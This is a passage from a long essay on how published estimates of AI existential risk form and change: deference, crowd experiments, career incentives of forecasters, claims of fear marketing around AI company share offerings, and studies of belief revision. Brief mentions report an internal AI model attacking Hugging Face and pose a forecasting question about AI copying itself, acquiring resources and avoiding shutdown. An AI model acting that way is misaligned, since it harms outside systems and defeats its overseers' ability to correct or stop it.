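The usual compromise is to give two numbers, as Hinton did, and to label one as an independent impression and the other as an estimate that takes other people's views into account. Stating independent impressions keeps each person's evidence available to everyone else and gives people a reason to work through the arguments. One of Samotsvety's founders thought it "very healthy" for the community that many people form their own views on AI risk, though he admitted that he had found it hard. A person who has spent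 an afternoon on the subject can ignore other people's conclusions but not the arguments they taught her, so her impression may mostly repeat the views of whichever writer she read. Calling it independent could then mislead people more than saying that she defers to that writer.

There is some survey evidence about whom people follow, but it concerns when advanced AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. In October 2022 Sam Clarke, an AI strategy researcher, and a colleague asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, and published the 91 responses in *Deference on AI Timelines*. The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't show what share of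 either community defers. It does suggest that those who defer tend to follow the same few people, so one person's mistake can spread widely.

Estimates of risk also cluster by employer. In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median of the 44 answers was 30%, but it was 70% among respondents from his own institute and 26% among those from OpenAI.

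Only five people said they worked at the institute, and conformity is just one possible explanation. People who think doom is likely may seek out an employer that agrees with them, and colleagues read the same papers. The researcher thought that his affiliation, or the forum discussion that had prompted the survey, might have influenced some answers. Another survey from the same period, with 75 respondents, had a median of only 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse. The two surveys went to different organisations and used different wording, so the gap can't be attributed to influence alone.

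One commenter on the first survey suggested that future surveys ask everybody for both numbers, and predicted that the all-things-considered estimates would be closer together. Comparing the two sets of estimates would be a simple way to measure deference. Another commenter suspected that less expert respondents defer to what they think is the expert consensus, which may depend on what experts are willing to say in public. If so, people who sincerely defer to experts would be repeating views that experts had adjusted to fit in with one another.

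People can also feel pressure to agree on methods. Nuño Sempere was uneasy about how his social circle treated Soares's objection to multiplying the probabilities of many steps. He thought people in it expected him to accept the objection outright, when he wanted to give it only some weight.

### Experiments on crowds

Psychologists and sociologists have tested how a crowd's accuracy changes when its members see one another's answers. The best-known warning comes from *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average answer, or every individual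 answer.

When students saw other people's answers, their own became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average didn't become much more accurate. The narrower range could also mislead an outsider, because the correct answer was more likely to lie near its edge or outside it. A policymaker who saw a dozen experts agree on 5–10% after a long discussion might be misled in the same way.

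Later experiments found that sharing estimates can make a group more accurate, depending on who sees whose answers. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola recruited 1,360 people online and placed them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. In some groups, each person had the same number of neighbours and saw their average answer. These groups' averages moved towards the truth over three rounds, because people who started close to it tended to revise their answers less. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person. Those groups' averages moved towards that person's answer, which made them more accurate only when that answer lay in the direction of the truth.

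Discussion may improve estimates more than seeing other people's numbers does. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. The audience answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

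These results may not hold for AI risk. The benefit in Becker's experiment depended on accurate people being more stubborn than inaccurate ones. That is plausible for calories, because someone who cooks a lot has reason to be confident. But Yudkowsky and LeCun are both very stubborn about AI, at opposite ends of the scale, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. The deference in Clarke's survey also looks more like that in a group with someone at the centre than in one where everybody has equal influence. Finally, the researchers in all of these experiments could tell whether exchange had helped because they could look up the answer, which nobody can yet do for AI catastrophe.

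### Earlier estimates in the XPT

The most direct evidence on copying in forecasts of AI catastrophe comes from the XPT. Before they forecast, participants received background information that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. If forecasters simply copied published numbers, the superforecasters and AI experts should have ended up with similar estimates. Their final estimates were far apart, so strong copying of a common source is an unlikely explanation for them.

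Weaker copying remains possible. If every forecaster had moved halfway towards the same published estimate on a logarithmic scale, a 64-fold gap between the groups would have shrunk to an eightfold one, about the size of the gap in their medians for extinction by 2100. Every forecaster received the background information, so there was no comparison group to show what people would have estimated without it. An organiser could test for copying by showing the earlier estimates to a random half of the forecasters.

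The XPT provides even less evidence about conformity within each group. Superforecasters and experts might each have moved towards the estimates of their own group while the gap between the groups remained. They had plenty of opportunity to do so, because they first discussed the questions in teams containing only one kind of forecaster. Such conformity could even preserve the gap, if changing one's mind meant disagreeing with colleagues.

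Compared as ratios, the individual estimates don't look much like copies of one another. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Apart from two much lower answers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. In percentage points, though, about half the superforecasters' estimates were between zero and 0.38%, which looks like close agreement. Many superforecasters may have shared a belief that the risk was tiny and then picked very different numbers to express it. The spread in their numbers therefore doesn't rule out that they took that belief from one another.

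## Whether status and self-interest shape the numbers

Someone who copies a respected colleague's estimate may sincerely believe it. People can also have an incentive to publish a number they don't quite believe, if it helps their career, employer or cause. Some of these incentives favor higher estimates and others favor lower ones.

| Possible motive | Who might have it | Effect on the published number |
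|---|---|---|
| Advertise how powerful a product is | Staff and shareholders of AI companies | Higher |
| Attract grants and recruits | Organisations that work on AI risk | Higher |
| Protect a product from regulation or public hostility | Staff and shareholders of AI companies | Lower |
| Avoid ridicule | Researchers whose colleagues find the subject silly | Lower |
| Show that one belongs to a group | Anyone whose colleagues share a view | Closer to the group's usual answer |
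| Win attention | Commentators, authors and podcast guests | More extreme, in either direction |

Employees of AI companies have reasons to give both high and low estimates, so a critic can attribute any estimate to self-interest. The critic can dismiss 20% as advertising for the product's power, or 0.1% as an attempt to shield it from regulators. Such an explanation is useful only if it predicts something that we wouldn't expect from honest belief, such as a gap between what people say in public and what they say in private.

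### Reputation and prizes

Economists have studied these motives in people who forecast growth and company profits. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out two theories that predict opposite distortions. In the first, a forecaster wants her clients to think she is well informed.

Suppose public information, which everyone has, points to economic growth of 2% next year, and her own research points to 6%. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 4%. More generally, if public information points to *μ* with precision *ν*, and her research points to *s* with precision *τ*, her honest forecast is

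$$\frac{\tau s + \nu\mu}{\tau+\nu}$$

Her clients also know the public figure. If they assume she is honest, they can work out from her 4% forecast that her research indicated 6%, and next year they will judge her research by comparing that 6% with actual growth. She expects growth of 4%, so she expects her research to look two points off. She can look better informed than she is by announcing a figure closer to what everyone already believed. If she announces 3%, her clients will infer that her research indicated 4%, which is the growth she expects.

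Clients who understand that a forecaster is tempted to shade her forecasts towards the consensus will stop taking them at face value. She can then credibly tell them whether her research points up or down, but not how far. Her forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus, but they are vaguer than an honest forecaster's would be. Sam Altman's "big enough to take seriously" is vague in this way, although someone who honestly couldn't be more precise might say the same.

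The second theory treats forecasting as a contest. Suppose 100 forecasters predict next year's economy, and those who are right split $100. An ordinary year has a 60% chance, and 60 forecasters predict one, so each of them can expect to win about $1. A recession has only a 10% chance, but if just two people predict it, each can expect to win $5. A forecaster who thinks a recession is unlikely may therefore still do best by predicting one. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters in such a contest exaggerate what they learn from their own research, even when their readers know they do.

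Both theories assume that somebody will eventually compare the forecast with the outcome. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) considers the case where nobody can. Forecasters who care only about their reputation, and don't know how good their own information is, would then repeat the public consensus, because departing from it might reveal that their information is poor. If they do know, they can use an extreme forecast to show confidence, which readers who can't check the forecast may mistake for knowledge. The theory therefore allows both copying and exaggeration in forecasts of extinction.

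Whether an estimate seems bold or cautious also depends on which consensus the forecaster has in mind. A p(doom) of 10% would be bold in a university department where most people say 1%, and cautious at a meeting like the 2026 summit on existential security, where the median was 25%. If people adjust their estimates towards those of their colleagues, estimates will look similar within each group and far apart between groups. Selection would produce the same pattern if each group attracted people who already held similar views, even if nobody adjusted their estimates.

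### Economists and stock analysts

Economic forecasters seem to exaggerate. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of US growth that Business Week published for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their own information a weight of 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13. If public information pointed to 2% growth and a forecaster's research to 6%, she would have announced about 3.1% instead of 2.5%. Overconfidence could produce the same result, since a forecaster who overrates her research will give it too much weight even if she isn't trying to impress anyone.

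The economist Owen Lamont looked for motives by comparing forecasters at different stages of their careers. He reasoned that if they cared only about accuracy, experience shouldn't affect how far they strayed from the consensus. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes an early version of his study, which covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models in Business Week's survey from 1971 to 1992. With every ten years of experience, economists' growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, a noticeable amount when growth is often only 2% or 3%. In the published version, *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Lamont concluded that forecasters became less accurate as they became more established, because they made more radical forecasts, which tend to be worse.

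The boldness of economists' forecasts changed little over their careers if they stayed with one employer. It increased most among 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves, and Lamont's explanation was that "when you own your own firm, you just want publicity more". Eleven people are a small sample, and growing confidence might lead someone both to start a firm and to make bolder forecasts.

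*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) used a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and its findings contradict Lamont's. The paper suggests that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both results. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey doesn't publish forecasters' names with their answers, so nobody can become famous for a bold forecast there. If that is the reason, the conflict between the two studies supports Lamont's view that forecasters want publicity.

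Bold forecasts are riskier for stock analysts early in their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, inexperienced ones were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making forecasts far from the consensus. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they understood this risk.

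This complicates an objection to Evan Hubinger's and Jacob Coxon's warnings. Gold points out that each has less than ten years of professional experience, and treats this as a reason to doubt that they are experts. But if AI researchers face the same pressures as stock analysts, junior people have the most to lose from an unpopular forecast, so their unpopular forecasts are more likely to be sincere. How much Hubinger risked depends on what his colleagues think, and a p(doom) above 10% is hardly a dissenting opinion at a company whose chief executive has said 25%.

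*Analyzing the Analysts*, by Hong and Kubik, found that optimistic stock analysts had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. When an analyst covered a company whose shares her employer was helping to sell, accuracy mattered less to her career and optimism mattered more. An AI company that is about to sell shares might also prefer employees who say its technology is safe. That would lower the p(doom) estimates its employees give, unless investors see danger as a good sign.

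It isn't clear whether these pressures are stronger or weaker when a question is as uncertain as this one. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory experiment in which people reported to evaluators who would later learn the truth. They reported more honestly when the answer was more uncertain. But the field studies that Marinovic and colleagues review found more herding in uncertain conditions and for distant dates, both of which apply to forecasts of extinction by 2100.

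### The charge of fear marketing

In 2026 many people suspected that AI companies were using fear to sell shares. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within the same fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown in the most advanced AI, released new flagship models and filed to go public. Hubinger's post in September, which some readers took for deliberate "fear marketing", came weeks before a share offering that, according to Axios, could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion.

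*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a discussion between Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, and two colleagues. Korosec accepted that many researchers and executives are sincerely worried. But she said that a company that warns its software might escape control is also telling investors that the software is extremely capable, and she thought the market might reward it for that. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the summer's incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face by an internal OpenAI model, looked to him like the work of companies that don't fully understand what their models are doing, not like polished publicity.

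The timing fits Korosec's account, but it also fits others. The same technical progress that made the companies valuable enough to go public could have made their researchers more afraid. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, whose resignation Anthropic presumably didn't plan. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement.

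Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic would repeat the warning to investors, in a prospectus mentioning "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is poor evidence for either side, because a lawyer might include the warning whether or not anyone at the company believed it. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong.

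Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. The warning therefore didn't ruin the sale, but showing that it helped would require knowing what the shares would have sold for without it.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) describes two cases in which the warnings also caused trouble for the company. In August the technology investor Gavin Baker publicly criticised Dario Amodei for feeding Americans' hostility to AI and their opposition to data centres, and urged him to speak more positively about his own industry. Amodei agreed that public hostility was a serious problem but blamed it on a lack of trust, not on companies' warnings. On 14 October Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's public pension funds as its comptroller, wrote to Anthropic asking it to pause the share offering. He cited Coxon's and Hubinger's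 statements and argued that a company calling for caution about AI should be equally cautious about going public. The funds had only about $7 million of their more than $325 billion indirectly invested in Anthropic, so he had little financial power over it.

### Beliefs that came before the companies

At least one critic of the warnings accepts that the concern is older than the share offerings. Sebastian Benthall, who develops software for modelling groups of interacting agents, complained about the warnings' timing in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), but granted that worries about extinction had been around for "quite a while" and had motivated many founders of AI companies. He also wrote that he might benefit from such fears himself. He favours regulating AI and hopes that people will use his software to design the institutions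 for it.

Some AI researchers gave estimates long before 2026, so they can't have invented their worries to sell shares that year. In Katja Grace's 2016 survey, five years before Anthropic's founding, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Shane Legg gave his estimate of 5–50% in 2011, when DeepMind was a new start-up.

Self-interest could still affect which worries the public hears about. A company might employ people who sincerely hold p(doom)s of 1%, 10% and 40%, and encourage only some of them to speak. The founders' early beliefs may also have been convenient. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is coming whatever she does can tell herself that it would be better if a careful person built it first. She then has a reason to start an AI company, and a reason to keep believing that the danger is real.

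### What Coxon gave up

People are easier to believe when they lose something by giving a warning. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, contrasts him with researchers at Google and elsewhere who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

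Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. The shares would gain value if his warning made investors more excited about AI and lose value if it led to strict regulation, so it is hard to say which way they would bias him. His post also brought him a huge audience, which could greatly help someone who wants a career as a critic of the industry. But a person who wanted only attention would probably have accused Anthropic of something. Coxon said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future.

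His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

When the most worried employees resign, the average p(doom) inside a company falls, even if everyone who stays is honest and nobody has changed their mind.

### Funders and communities

Organisations that study AI risk have their own financial interests. Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both linked to the effective altruism movement, have paid for some of AI Impacts' work. Scientific American reported that some researchers therefore suspect the movement influenced the questions about extinction in Grace's survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda".

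Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction. She also said her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assume, and added, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something."

A funder can influence which questions a survey includes, and the wording of those questions affects the answers. The funder has much less control over how thousands of outside researchers answer. A better test for an effect would be for an organisation without such funding to put the same questions to a random half of the same list.

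Besides funding AI Impacts, Open Philanthropy employed Joe Carlsmith when he wrote his report on power-seeking AI, and Ajeya Cotra wrote her forecast of AI timelines, which many people defer to, for the same organisation. A reader who consulted all three might not realise that they share a funder. But Open Philanthropy also asked David Thorstad to review Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith published Thorstad's estimate of one in five million with the others. This choice of reviewer suggests that Open Philanthropy did not only want frightening numbers.

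Funders can influence published estimates without asking anyone to exaggerate. If they pay people who already think AI is dangerous, those people can stay in the field, write reports and train newcomers, while sceptics find other work. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider version of this process. It examines the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Newcomers, for example, may learn the arguments from people who can also offer them jobs.

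A high p(doom) could be useful as a sign of group membership, but it is hard to tell how much this changes anyone's number. The Samotsvety forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the forecasting group gave lower estimates than the full group. The difference might come from a wish to fit in, but it might equally come from the arguments that effective altruists spend their time discussing, or from the beliefs that drew them to the movement.

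### Public and private answers

People have less reason to say things for show if nobody will know who said them. The Philadelphia survey identifies forecasters only by code numbers, partly because its organisers hope that economists will then say what they believe without worrying about being wrong or feeling pressure to conform. But nobody can hold an anonymous forecaster responsible for a careless forecast.

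However, anonymity doesn't guarantee a different answer. Marinovic and colleagues report that economists often seem to give the Philadelphia survey the forecast they have already prepared for the public. Doing so saves work, and some may fear that the survey's editor would notice a mismatch. The researchers also found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous survey than in a public one. Forecasters may have felt free to depart from the consensus when nobody could see their names, or they may have exaggerated more because they couldn't be embarrassed.

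Grace's survey didn't publish anyone's answers under their name, so respondents couldn't become famous by giving a high number or lose a promotion by giving an unpopular one. A desire for publicity therefore can't explain their median of 5%. But the team looked up the careers of at least some respondents and so knew who they were, and a researcher worried about her reputation might not have fully trusted the team to keep her answers private.

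Very high estimates are far more common in Wikipedia's table of public statements than in Grace's survey. This could happen even if nobody exaggerated in public, because someone with a p(doom) of 80% is more likely to want to talk about it, and interviewers are more likely to invite her.

An experimenter could separate exaggeration from selection by recruiting one group of AI researchers and randomly choosing half to answer in private. Those researchers would know that the team would delete the link between their names and their answers, while the rest would know that their numbers would appear online beside their names and employers. Both halves would read the same question, which would specify the event and deadline.

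Participants would have to agree to publication before learning which group they were in. Otherwise the people most afraid of publicity would drop out of only the public group, and the two groups would again contain different kinds of people. The experimenter should also exclude anyone who has already published a p(doom), since they would probably repeat it in either group, as the economists did.

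Each motive would then affect the answers differently. If employees of AI companies use high numbers as advertising, their public answers should be higher than their private ones. If they are protecting a product, their public answers should be lower. If researchers in general are afraid of ridicule, public answers should be lower at universities too. A desire to fit in would bring the public answers of people with the same employer closer together, while a desire for attention would spread them out. A third group, whose answers only their colleagues would see, could help to distinguish these last two motives.

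The experiment would measure only the gap between what people believe and what they are willing to say. It would miss people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief. A founder whose optimism helps her sleep, or a campaigner whose fear gives her work meaning, would give the same number in private as in public. It would also miss the influence of funders on who becomes a researcher.

It wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose the experimenter compares the logarithms of the odds, so that a few very high answers don't dominate. If these have a standard deviation *σ*, and publicity shifts them by *δ*, then the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level is about

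$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 2, slightly more than among the summit's guests, about 130 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of the odds, roughly the difference between 5% and 10%. The summit's 59 respondents would be too few, but a tenth of the respondents to Grace's 2023 survey would be enough.

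## What makes published estimates change

Liam Robins's p(doom) rose fivefold in a year, and Joe Carlsmith's at least doubled. Nobody can check either revision against the outcome. But probability theory limits how a rational person's estimates can change over time, and in a few studies researchers have asked the same people more than once to see what changes their minds.

### Why a revision should come as a surprise

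Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and is certain that next year's evidence will bring her to 20%. She should say 20% now, since she already knows where the evidence will lead. More generally, a rational estimate equals the average of the estimates the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If *C* is an event that would change her mind and *U* is an AI catastrophe, then

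$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average to her current estimate (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Her estimate will probably rise, but she can't expect it to rise on average, because the less likely fall would be four times as large as the rise.

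The same rule limits how likely a sceptic can think a large upward revision is. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't rationally see more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

With extinction, the average includes futures in which the forecaster is dead. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, of which 4 points fall before 2030. If she is alive in 2030, her estimate should on average be

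$$\frac{0.20-0.04}{1-0.04} \approx 16.7\%$$

A rational forecaster who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe by a fixed date should expect her estimate to fall slightly as time passes without one. When most people's estimates rise, either the news was worse than they expected or they weren't updating rationally.

### How much movement is too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test of whether people revise their beliefs too much. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an estimate of 50% and zero for complete certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

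$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0) - E\left[p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

Once the answer is known, no uncertainty remains and the last term is zero. Someone who starts at 10% should therefore expect a total movement of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. In the simplest case, a forecaster revises only once, when the answer is known. Her estimate has a 10% chance of rising to 100%, a movement of 0.81, and a 90% chance of falling to zero, a movement of 0.01. The average is 0.09, and this average would be the same if the news arrived gradually.

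A jump from 10% to 50% is a movement of 0.16, nearly twice what the forecaster should expect over the whole life of the question. If people at 10% typically moved that much, they would be overreacting to news or answering at random. One such jump proves nothing. Suppose she had a one-in-nine chance of hearing news that would take her to 50%, and would otherwise drop to 5%. Her expected movement was then

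$$\tfrac{1}{9}(0.16) + \tfrac{8}{9}(0.0025) = 0.02$$

and her expected uncertainty fell by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.07. Eight forecasters in nine would make a small revision that nobody noticed, and the ninth would look erratic.

The test is better at detecting estimates that go back and forth. Paul Christiano said he might answer 33% one day and 66% on another. Moving from 33% to 66% and back once would use up nearly all the movement that someone starting at 33% should expect before the question is settled. Few people publish enough estimates of the same event to be tested this way, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI models forecasts every week. If its median for 2050 alternated between 6% and 5% each week, the movement would total about 0.13 by the deadline, more than twice the 0.056 expected from a starting estimate of 6%.

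Augenblick and Rabin's equation describes someone who has already worked out everything their evidence implies, which real people haven't done. Carlsmith revised his estimate partly because he noticed that it conflicted with his other beliefs, and Robins revised his because he changed how he weighed other people's opinions. Such revisions can be improvements, but they mean that either the old estimate or the new one was mistaken, and the size of the change can't show which.

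### Eight weeks of argument

After the forecasters in the XPT had failed to converge, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people debated during April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given extinction by AI a probability below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped recruit them.

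The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and could question AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for events that might change their minds.

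| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the slight convergence among the sceptics depends on the choice of average, because their median estimate rose while their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed theirs to correct a typing error.

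Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but most didn't attribute the change to the sceptics. Three cited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4, which had just come out. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk. A fourth had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability to AI takeovers outside the study's definition of a catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The sixth gave no reason.

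The six people who revised in the same direction had all lived through the same two months, so their agreement is less suspicious than it would be if each had received separate news. One of them wrote that the response to the risk had exceeded even "my (fairly high) expectations". That person revised only for the part that came as a surprise, as the rule requires.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains why the groups stayed so far apart. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Nate Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's method. The argument could change someone's estimate a great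 deal, but only one concerned participant is on record as making it, so the sceptics may hardly have heard it.

Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned participants' was 2045. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

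The medians were also far apart for an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, at 1% and 32%. The disagreement was therefore not mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Events that would change people's minds

Events might change estimates even if argument doesn't. The participants and staff suggested about 250 questions, most of which would have answers by 2030, and the institute collected forecasts on the best 33. It then calculated how much each answer could be expected to change a person's p(doom), based on the size of the change and the chance that the event would happen. A question therefore scores low if a forecaster considers the event almost impossible, even if the event would raise her p(doom) a lot.

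One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without those abilities appearing. For a typical pair of opponents, though, the answer could be expected to shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

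One reason is that the sceptics started with low estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect to change it much, whatever the question. Different questions also mattered to the two groups. Those that mattered most to the concerned participants tended to be about whether researchers could align AI, while the sceptics gave more weight to questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power and did harm. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, though often debated in public, mattered little to either group.

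Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among people they trust would signal surprising news, but their data can't rule out a wish to agree with their peers. A forecaster who plans to change her estimate when her peers change theirs may also count the same news twice, once when she hears it and again when they react to it.

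McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction by AI and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases only if an earlier event happened first. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

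The team scored how informative each question was as a percentage of the maximum possible, which would be learning for certain whether AI causes extinction by 2100.

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Developers spend over $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 1.6% |
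| A computer passes the Turing test under the terms of a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |

The last two rows come from a comparison set of ten popular questions on public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than every popular one. Among questions with answers by 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative as the average popular one. This suggests that much of the AI news people follow most closely should hardly affect their p(doom). The forecasting sites choose questions for their interest to users rather than their effect on p(doom), so the low scores are not a serious criticism of the sites.

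However, there were only eight forecasters, all sceptical superforecasters who answered quickly. They were also predicting their own reactions, which people can do badly. Carlsmith, for example, was alarmed by progress that he had roughly expected. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to the forecasters, starting in 2030, to see whether they changed their estimates as they had predicted.

### An evening at Harvard

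A public talk changed its audience's views more than eight weeks of argument had changed the sceptics' views. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book. He summarised the case for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing objections raised by Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, and took questions from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical anonymous polls taken before and after the talk.

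The researchers used Katja Grace's survey wording about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both answers for 89 of them. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the poll offered only seven ranges, so the median could move only in large steps. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 gave the same answer twice.

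Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. The average among those who had heard a great deal rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, too few to show that experts in general would become less worried. Before the talk, estimates did not differ noticeably by how much people knew.

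Rational learning could explain why the newcomers' estimates changed more than the experts'. An argument should change someone's estimate mainly the first time they hear it, and the experts had presumably heard these arguments before. Simple persuasion explains the difference equally well, because newcomers who have heard only one side may agree with whoever spoke last, and Soares is one of the most worried people in the field. To tell the two explanations apart, an organiser could randomly assign half of the newcomers to hear an equally good sceptic instead. If the sceptic lowered estimates as easily as Soares raised them, the choice of speaker would explain more of the change than the evidence did.

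Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the arguments. People who are asked the same question again right after a talk may feel that they should change their answer. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and any who left because they were unimpressed would be missing from the comparison. The researchers also asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew before. All 89 people heard the same speaker, so the very small *p*-values show only that this event changed this audience's answers.

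### The same people nine months later

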